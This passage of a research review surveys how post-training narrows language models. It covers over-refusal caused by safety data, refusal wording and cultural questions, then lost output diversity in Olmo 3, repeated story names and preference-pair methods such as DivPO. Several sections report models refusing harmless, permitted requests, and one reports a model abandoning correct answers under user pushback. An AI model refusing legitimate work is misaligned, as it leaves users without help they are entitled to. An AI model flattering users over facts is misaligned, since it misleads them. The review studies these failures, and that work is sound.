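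They started from a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and refused only 3.6% of these edited prompts. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, along with 96% of looser rewordings that left out some of the original details. When ordinary instructions received 80% of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of the edited prompts and 45% of the looser rewordings. Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful originals, as the similarity explanation predicts.

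Adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions to the training data was a poor remedy, as the model still refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Replacing those instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the edited prompts reduced that rate to 1%. On harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. But the model also became less safe. On the test with the largest increase, the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

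A model that refuses almost all school mathematics is far more cautious than Lu and colleagues' models, so a developer with a milder problem should expect a smaller gain. Still, the comparison shows that a few examples close to the harmful prompts can help more than thousands of unrelated ones.

### Blocks of data and accidental cues

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate blocks, such as one for coding and another for refusals. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *Chunky Post-Training* that a model can learn to associate a block's behaviour with accidental features of its prompts. They studied Tulu 3, whose training data is public.

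Tulu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues searched its 940,000 SFT prompts and found several examples in which the response declined to give technical details of the phone. The model apparently learned from them to refuse questions that mention the iPhone 13, when it could have learned to protect confidential information. Even in a huge dataset, a handful of refusals can have this effect if they make up most of the examples that share a cue.

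Keyword searches only work when someone can guess the cue. TURF is a tool built for other cases. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, and the tool sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a faulty reply, TURF picks out a description of what went wrong, finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses, and counts the kinds of prompt those responses answered.

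Tulu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language. TURF matched this behavior to training responses full of code, and 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

These counts show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. About 11,000 prompts teach Tulu 3 to challenge users' assumptions, and about 250 of them credit an invention to the wrong person, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Removing examples of this kind reduced the mistaken denials, as did adding questions that credit the right inventor, with correct answers. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the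 false claims, so correcting the imbalance did little or no harm to the intended behaviour.

Leaving out the whole block lowered the rate of wrong denials further, which suggests that examples in different formats had reinforced each other. Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some learned cues and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The cues also persisted in larger versions of Tulu 3, up to 405 billion parameters.

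Murray and colleagues looked for similar failures in commercial models from late 2025. They used a search tool, SURF, which typically writes 360 prompts per round, keeps those with the worst replies and uses their features to write the next round. They report the share of unjustified refusals among the 75 prompts that the search finally selected: 100% for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages don't measure how often the models refuse in ordinary use. A model that very rarely refuses harmless requests could still score 100% if the search found 75 that it refuses.

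When Murray and colleagues reworded the selected prompts and sampled many replies, the models typically still failed tens of percent of the time. Giving the Claude models Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures.

### The wording of a refusal

The replies in safety examples often begin with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. The harmless prompts below come from XSTest, a hand-written set of requests that sound dangerous, and the harmful ones come from MaliciousInstruct.

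| Safety replies in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answered | Mistral-7B, harmless answered | Mistral-7B, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Without the stock sentence, the models answered many more harmless prompts and a few more harmful ones. Reasons that named the action, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", worked better than reasons about "this kind of behavior".

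The word "sorry" seems to explain only part of the damage. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, down from 71%. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one standard form raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from repeating the same opening, perhaps because the model easily learns to use it in response to words like "kill".

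In another test, the researchers added the stock refusal only to replies to prompts that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other versions of the model still answered 88% to 90%. When the word was "money", the share of harmless "money" prompts answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to any of the other four words. Only six points of the 24-point drop, or three of the 50 test prompts, were therefore specific to "money".

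The wording of refusals matters in preference pairs too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen refusals for DPO. Human-written refusals, which were improbable under the model being trained, inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other skills. Refusals that the model itself generated from a special instruction did not have these effects.

DPO can also reduce over-refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on safety examples in Hausa refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. After DPO, it refused 11% of them and still refused every harmful prompt. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were now in poor Hausa, because DPO doesn't directly reward fluent writing.

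### Does refusal erase the answer?

A model that refuses a harmless question may have lost the answer or may still be able to produce it. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, using 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions concerned subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of these sensitive questions and 12.4% of a set of everyday ones.

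When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues took the first-token probabilities of the valid answer options and rescaled them to add up to one. They used these probabilities to calculate an average answer and compared it with the survey average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On sensitive questions, these withheld answers scored 0.718, and the answers models gave freely scored 0.690. The researchers use the term "alignment veto" to mean that training blocks an answer the model could otherwise give, and often a more accurate one.

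The claim about accuracy is weaker. The gap is small, and the two scores may largely compare different questions, some of which have more predictable answers. For most sensitive questions, the model studied most closely for this purpose either always refused or always answered. The gap in average scores also did not appear in a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the withheld distributions were still closer to the survey in most instruction-tuned models.

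Two studies provide better evidence that the answers survive. Zahraei and colleagues identified a direction in a model's internal vectors that controls refusal. They moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100% by varying the direction's strength, and when they removed it, the model gave the answer that its hidden probabilities had favoured. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that when models refuse harmless requests, tokens that would begin a helpful reply remain among the candidates.

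Refusals also increased without an obvious loss of knowledge. OLMo-3 32B refused 9% of sensitive questions after SFT, 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it still gave were slightly more accurate after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

A different prompt can recover some withheld answers. Asking how an average person from a country would respond reduced refusals and brought the average answer closer to the survey. But it also narrowed the range of answers, so the overall distribution moved slightly further from real opinion. On nine of the 29 sensitive questions, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but inaccurately, and Zahraei and colleagues expect only new training data to help.

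### How much over-refusal is worth accepting

Some over-refusal can be reasonable when the model can't tell who is asking or why. If a request has probability $p$ of being harmful, answering a harmful request costs $H$, and refusing a harmless one costs $C$, then refusing is better when

$$pH>(1-p)C$$

If one request in 100 is harmful, refusing them all makes sense only if a harmful answer is more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. That could be true of instructions for making a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe of shoplifting tips. A dangerous answer is worse partly because it can't be taken back, while a refused user can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Bai and colleagues wanted to eliminate evasiveness, but they accept that it could be a virtue in some contexts.

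Unnecessary refusals affect some people more than others. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model cited the risk of discrimination when it refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

Frequent refusal doesn't guarantee safety either. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.8% and 0.16%. Across the 21 models, the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

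Despite that correlation, making a model more willing to answer will usually let through more harmful requests if the model doesn't also get better at recognising them. The correlation can arise because models differ in how well they recognise harmful requests, and better recognition improves both rates.

Experiments that change a single model are more informative, and their results are mixed. *OPIUM* (2026) starts with a method that strengthens refusal by altering Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors. The method cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. The OPIUM adjustment raised full answers to 61.3% and harmful compliance to 27.5%. The adjusted model was better than the original on both measures, but it lost nearly three quarters of the earlier reduction in harmful compliance.

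Other methods avoided this drawback. Qi and colleagues adjust token probabilities while the model writes, using the difference between its predictions with and without an extreme safety instruction. On average across five datasets, refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35% and refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. Chen and colleagues push apart the internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts during safety fine-tuning, whereas DCR does this in a separate stage beforehand. They also adjust the gradients, and report relative gains over the next-best methods of up to 14% in answering harmless prompts and 1.2% in safety.

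Even where reducing over-refusal leads a model to answer more harmful requests, how much this matters depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose that one in 100 dangerous-sounding requests is harmful and that Kim and Kim's results for Llama apply. Out of 10,000 requests, training on reasons without the stock refusal would produce about 3,200 more answers to harmless requests and four more to harmful ones. That looks like a good trade if the four are about shoplifting, but it could be a terrible one if they are about weapons, so developers have reason to accept more over-refusal on some subjects than on others.

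## Olmo 3: tracing lost variety to its training data

Most developers keep their training data and intermediate models private, so outsiders can only guess which stage of training narrowed a model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used them to follow one 7-billion-parameter base model through three training routes.

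The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data contains about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. After SFT, both sets of models go through DPO and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

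Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3: the base model, three versions each of Think and Instruct, and six of RL-Zero. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested opinions, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. For Think, they removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

### Measuring the spread of 16 answers

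The main measure of diversity compares the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The distance between two answers is 0 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The diversity for a prompt is the average distance over all 120 pairs of answers.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It is 1 for 16 identical answers, 2 for two unrelated groups of eight, and 16 if every answer is unrelated to the rest. To compute it, one divides the 16-by-16 table of similarities by 16, finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and takes

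$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

Neither average distance nor the Vendi score measures coverage. Fifteen identical answers and one unrelated answer have an average distance of 0.125 and a Vendi score of 1.3. Sixteen answers in which every pair differs by 0.125 have the same average distance but a Vendi score of 2.0. A user who needs the one unrelated answer would prefer the first set, even though its Vendi score is lower.

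Across the 15 tasks, the average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The wording of the answers often became more varied at the same time. In Think's stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the stories themselves became more similar, with the embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

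### Where each route lost its variety

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced variety by 4 points in Think and by 23 in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data used earlier in training. Think had learned from two teachers that produce similar answers, so it had already lost most of its variety before DPO began. Instruct had learned from broader sources and had more variety left to lose.

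However, the Instruct row is misleading on its own, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, then DPO cut it to 39% and reinforcement learning to 34%. The broader data therefore restored variety to a model that had already narrowed. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repair such a model, but it doesn't show how much variety the same data would have preserved if training had started from the base model.

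DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity, compared with 11% of Think's. One possible reason is that Think's chosen and rejected answers both resembled what the model already wrote, so training had little to change. But the preference pairs also differed. Think's roughly 200,000 pairs each matched a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, while Instruct's 260,000 also included pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 and longer conversations. The SFT data differed in more than the number of teachers, since Instruct's included examples of calling software tools and left out the reasoning. Isolating the effect of the teachers would require training the same base model on the same prompts and changing only which teachers wrote the answers.

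The two training routes ended at similar points, 38% and 34%, so Karouzos and colleagues suggest that data determines when a model loses variety but not how much it keeps in the end. Two routes are weak evidence for a general limit, especially since these two share an SFT stage, many DPO prompts and a reinforcement learning method.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, the base model's training had already included instructions and examples of reasoning, which improved its scores. The model may therefore have lost some variety before the first measurement.

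RL-Zero kept far more variety, but its answers were much worse. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. How much diversity RL-Zero kept also depended on the type of reward. The version rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and the version rewarded for working code kept 88%.

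Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering explains Think's narrow answers. They made the Think models skip the reasoning and concluded that this recovered no diversity. That is right for most tasks, but their detailed results show that diversity rose for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. However, the summaries became much worse. Without the reasoning, the judge preferred Think's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 13% of the time, down from 38%. Much of the regained variety may therefore have been bad summaries.

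### Questions about values

Losing variety matters more when people legitimately disagree. PRISM, a set of conversations about contested subjects, was among the tasks that lost the most variety. The finished Think and Instruct models both kept only 22% of the base model's diversity on it, and the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. SFT caused most of the loss on both routes, leaving Think with 25% and Instruct with 35%. On WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, the finished Think model kept 52% and Instruct 35%.

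Karouzos and colleagues also used a language model trained to detect whether one text supports or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that a model's answers contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become similar in overall meaning but still made conflicting claims, which could reflect different viewpoints or simple inconsistency. None of the measures shows which viewpoints disappeared.

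The AI judge chose the finished models' PRISM answers over the base model's more than 90% of the time, so some of the variety lost in training probably came from rambling or irrelevant answers.

A model can also lose variety without becoming more accurate. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Think kept only 21% of the base model's diversity. Its accuracy on one attempt fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, and its chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Taking a majority vote among the 16 answers made accuracy worse, because the model kept repeating the same misconceptions.

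### Lost mistakes and lost solutions

Karouzos and colleagues could separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing on six tasks because the answers could be checked. They measured the average distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If training only removes mistakes, the distance among all answers falls while the distance among correct answers stays the same.

| Task and model | Distance among all answers | Distance among correct answers |
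|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions, base | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| Following format instructions, Instruct | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| HumanEval programming, base | 0.411 | 0.123 |
| HumanEval programming, Instruct | 0.093 | 0.091 |

In programming, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work. Variety among working programs fell by only 0.032, a tenth of the total drop. In following format instructions, the correct answers were nearly as varied as the rest, and training made them much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues report that 83% of the loss on that task came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the averages in the table give a higher share. For the mathematics tasks, they report a share of 57% to 64%.

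The small loss in programming is less certain than it looks. A problem counts only if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and only 18% of the base model's programs worked. The base model's figure therefore comes from fewer and probably easier problems, which may have fewer natural solutions. Embeddings made for ordinary text can also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of working programs directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Think, structural variety fell only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval, but from 0.93 to 0.59 on MBPP, another set of programming problems.

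Varied solutions can make majority voting more effective, because wrong answers that differ from one another can be outvoted. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied. A majority vote over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

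### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked directly at what narrowed models write, which is hard to tell from diversity scores. They collected 20,000 stories by asking four models to "write a story", or something equally open. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model.

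Eleven words together appeared in 88.3% of the stories: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as "keeper" and "clockmaker", and "lighthouse". A lighthouse featured in 51.2%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Because Olmo's training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the lost variety. To find the fiction among billions of documents, they had a language model label 200,000 passages as fiction or not, then trained a small, fast classifier on those labels. In a test, the classifier found 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it marked as fiction were something else. The researchers then counted how many times per million words each of the 11 words appeared in each collection.

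| Word | Contemporary novels | Fiction in Olmo's pretraining data | Fiction in Olmo's post-training data | Stories written by Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Neither novels nor web fiction can explain these rates. The two names are much more common in the post-training data, but Olmo still writes "Elara" about 60 times as often as it appears there, and "lighthouse" nearly 200 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data (just under 4%) contain any of the 11 words. Much of the rest is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons.

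The most common class in the training data doesn't always become the most common in the model's output. A developer who checked the training set for balance would have expected the model to write too much fan fiction, and might never have checked how often it wrote about lighthouse keepers.

However, the 4% figure combines answers to very different requests. Most of the stories came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes one WildChat user who asked for many versions of a time-travel story and typically supplied the characters' names, backstories and main events. A model trained on such examples gets little practice choosing names. The 11 words may be much more common in stories written for requests that leave such details open, and their frequency there would better indicate what Olmo does when someone simply asks for a story.

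The result also depends on how finely the classes are divided. Fan fiction may be the largest genre, but its stories may be spread over thousands of characters. Imagine that one name appears in 3% of stories and 97 other names in 1% each. A strong enough preference for familiar text could have the effect of raising those shares to the fifth power and rescaling them to total 100%, which would take the leading name from 3% to 71%. The most common name could therefore come from a small genre.

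Preference pairs are another possible explanation, since DPO responds to how often a kind of answer wins compared with how often it loses. Hamilton and Mimno found the 11 words in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the chosen DPO stories and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. They did not count rejected stories. If the words had appeared in 4% of those, this kind of story would rise from 3% to 98% of the model's output under the earlier formula for chosen and rejected shares, with $\beta=0.1$. The 4% is invented, but anyone with the data could count the real share.

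Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training may favour these stories because they seem safest, since many of the others contain copyrighted characters or adult content. Their search shows where the words occur, but not whether those 3,053 stories caused the habit. A direct test would be to remove the stories and retrain the model, as Murray and colleagues did with Tulu 3's questions about inventors.

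### Banning the favourite names

The same pattern appears when prompts are less open. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each main prompt contained five pictures, or the words for them, which the story had to include in order. The models chose the characters' names.

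On average, a model gave its favourite name to more than a fifth of its named characters. As a broader measure, Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculate the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name. If name $i$ appears $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The average was 7.3%, the same as if a model picked equally often from about 14 names. Real-world popularity doesn't explain which names the models used most. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the five most popular in the official records. In French, Leo topped both lists, but 16.6% of the characters had that name, compared with only 0.7% of births.

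The study did not examine training data, so it can't confirm where the names came from. It did test the effect of suppressing the most common answers one by one. When told to avoid its 20 most common names, a typical model began repeating others. One version of Gemma often used Hemlock, and another Fitzwilliam. The chance of a shared name still fell, to about 1.6%, but many of the replacements were not real names. The share of characters whose names appear in official records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

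Llama 3.3 70B had the worst result. It rarely named its characters before the ban but did so much more often afterward, apparently because the ban mentioned names. It called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its chance of a shared name rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

A better remedy was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling. This cut the chance of a shared name by 89%. Adding a program that tracked earlier choices and rejected overused names raised the reduction to 95%. The share of real names in English stayed at 44%. The full method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request.

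The benefit is hard to see in any single story, because Elara is a good name and its repetition only becomes tiresome to someone who reads many stories. Three readers compared stories from this method with ordinary ones. In the eight comparisons where a majority had a preference, they preferred the new names six times, which could easily be chance.

### When two models write every pair

Counting words can also miss habits that come from whoever wrote the training answers. About half of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs come from a method called delta learning, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer. This method needs no judge because the large model's answers are usually better. But any difference between the two models then predicts which answer is chosen, even if it is unrelated to quality.

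Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts the label. If the large model shows the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the small model in a share $p_r$, someone who saw only that feature could pick the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models won't change this, because the gap between their habits stays the same. The gap can even be larger within one subject, such as mathematics, than it is overall.

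This could nearly eliminate answers without bullet points, even though nobody had objected to them. When only one answer in a pair has bullet points, it wins 56 times for every 6 times it loses. If DPO fully learned those odds at $\beta=0.1$, a model that had used bullet points half the time would omit them in about one of every five billion answers.

Real generators differ enough for this to be a concern. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text and boxed answers, in answers to school mathematics problems. Given one chosen and one rejected answer, a simple classifier that used only these features would rank them correctly 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% for another. Length was also a strong clue. Qwen3-32B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 81% of pairs. In a dataset with many generators and an AI judge, by comparison, the chosen answer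 was longer in 55% of pairs.

Evidence from Olmo 3 suggests that such pairs can transfer more than formatting. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object with a remark such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, so the rate at which it kept the right answer, the acceptable response, fell from 88% to 68%.

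Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs written by these two models, the rate rose to 35%. It fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred. Pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from a pool of 23 models had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

Yet the training data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11, and the model didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't help. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full effect, so the signal was apparently spread thinly over the whole set.

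The same route might help explain the name Elara. If the model that writes the chosen answers favours certain names, Olmo could learn the same preference from pairs that contain no stories. Nobody has tested this. Nobody has also measured Olmo's diversity after training on each half of the preference data separately, which would show whether the two-model pairs caused much of Instruct's 23-point loss.

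One remedy is to use more generators, so that the preferred answer doesn't always have the same model's habits. Curci and colleagues prove that this removes the shortcut if a habit is unrelated to quality. But if better models also tend to write longer answers, length will still predict which answer is preferred. To test the remedy, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores, paired answers from different tiers, and always marked the answer from the higher tier as preferred. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of mathematics, programming and other skills.

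| Model trained | Two generators (average of five pairs) | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators with an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the first three models, using more generators closed between 16% and 39% of the gap to the judged data. Most of that improvement came from one instruction-following test. The judge therefore contributed more than the number of generators did, at least to these scores. Curci and colleagues did not measure diversity, so it is unknown whether models trained on the nine-generator data would also keep more of the styles that two-generator data teaches them to avoid.

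## Choosing preference pairs for variety

If the choice of pairs helps remove acceptable answers, choosing different pairs should bring some of them back, even with the same loss. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diverse Preference Optimization* with a method called DivPO, which keeps the ordinary DPO loss, with $\beta=0.1$, and changes only which answers become "chosen" and "rejected".

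### How DivPO picks a pair

For each prompt, DivPO samples a pool of answers from the model and scores them with a reward model. It then uses a threshold $\rho$ to form two sets. If $\rho$ is 20%, the good set contains every answer in the top 20% of the range of scores, and the poor set contains every answer in the bottom 20%. DivPO uses the rarest answer in the good set as the chosen answer and the most common answer in the poor set as the rejected one, whereas DPO commonly pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Training then proceeds as usual.

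Suppose a model gives ten answers to "Please suggest a drink":

| Answer | Number of answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, well written | 5 | 10, 9.6, 9.4, 9.1, 8.8 |
| Tea | 1 | 8.5 |
| Cocoa | 1 | 7.4 |
| Coffee, rambling | 2 | 2, 1.5 |
| Seawater | 1 | 0 |

The pair depends on $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Good set | Poor set | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in DPO) | Best coffee | Seawater | Coffee beats seawater |
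| 10% | Four coffees | Seawater | Coffee beats seawater |
| 20% | Five coffees, tea | Rambling coffees, seawater | Tea beats rambling coffee |
| 30% | Five coffees, tea, cocoa | Rambling coffees, seawater | Tea or cocoa beats rambling coffee |

At 10%, tea misses the cut-off of 9, so it can't be the preferred answer in a pair. At 20%, tea is preferred, but no pair has seawater as the rejected answer, because rambling coffee is the more common poor answer. The cut-offs are also relative to the pool, so some answers would land in the poor set even if all ten were excellent.

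The example measures rarity by counting drinks, which assumes that the drink is the difference that matters. Lanchantin and colleagues used three automatic measures: how improbable the answer is under the model, how uncommon its words are in the pool, and which answer another language model selects as the most unusual. These measures can favor different answers. A strangely worded recommendation of coffee may be less probable than a plain recommendation of tea, in which case the probability measure would favor the coffee answer.

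### Personas and stories

In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. The original model named more than 10% of these people Astrid. Every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so DivPO drew its preferred and rejected answers from the same set, choosing rare personas as preferred and common ones as rejected. Extra pairs trained the model to prefer valid formatting, and the DPO baseline used only pairs of this kind.

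The table shows results from 10,000 requests, using DivPO's word-frequency measure. "Online" means training drew new answers from the current model at every step.

| Model | Valid answers | Distinct first names | Distinct cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 46% | about 1,390 | about 630 |
| DPO | 99% | about 2,280 | about 1,040 |
| DivPO | 99% | about 4,900 | about 2,750 |
| Online DPO | 100% | about 1,160 | about 320 |
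| Online DivPO | 100% | about 5,190 | about 4,530 |

The published diversity score is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid answers. By this measure, ordinary DPO reduced the variety of names from 30% to 23%. But ordinary DPO also doubled the number of valid answers, so 10,000 requests would have produced more distinct names than before. Online DPO did reduce the number of distinct names, even though no label favoured one valid persona over another. DivPO produced far more distinct names and cities in both settings.

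Online DivPO may do better because it draws fresh samples as the model changes, so it starts rejecting names that become too common and choosing names that become rare. With fixed pairs, "Astrid" remains the rejected answer even after the model has almost stopped using it.

An outside reward model gave similar scores to the valid answers from all these models. That is the only evidence that quality didn't drop, since the format check would accept a city that doesn't exist.

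The drawback was clearer in the story experiment, where the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues counted the distinct words in 16 answers (80 words in all) and had a reward model compare the answers with the original Llama's. These results use probability as the measure of rarity.

| Training | Distinct words | Win rate against original Llama |
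|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 84% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 10% | 34.3 | 84% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 20% | 44.4 | 76% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 30% | 54.3 | 68% |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 50% | 72.1 | 40% |

The paper's summary reports 74.6% more diversity than DPO with similar win rates, but the diversity figure comes from $\rho=30\%$, where the win rate is 16 points lower. At the setting that matches DPO's win rate, the gain in distinct words is 10%. The reward model used to judge win rates also chose the training pairs, so it isn't an independent judge.

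In a broader test, models trained on real chat prompts answered general requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. DPO cut the number of distinct words in 32 answers from 1,393 to 995. With DivPO at $\rho=40\%$, the count was 1,455, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 42.3%, compared with 41.3% for DPO. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but DivPO avoided the loss of variety without an obvious loss of quality. At $\rho=50\%$, the win rate fell to 31.3% and the answers became twice as long as DPO's. The probability measure may have caused this, since longer answers are less probable as a whole, so they count as rarer.

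### Answers the model no longer samples

DivPO can only choose among answers that the model produces. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, add candidates from the base model, which has not yet lost them. Their method, ReDiPO, draws 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from the instruction-tuned model. The tuned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, and filters remove unsafe and low-quality ones. ReDiPO then pairs answers with similar reward scores and labels the more distinctive one "chosen". An answer's distinctiveness is

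$$D(r_i)=1-\max_{j\ne i}\,\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

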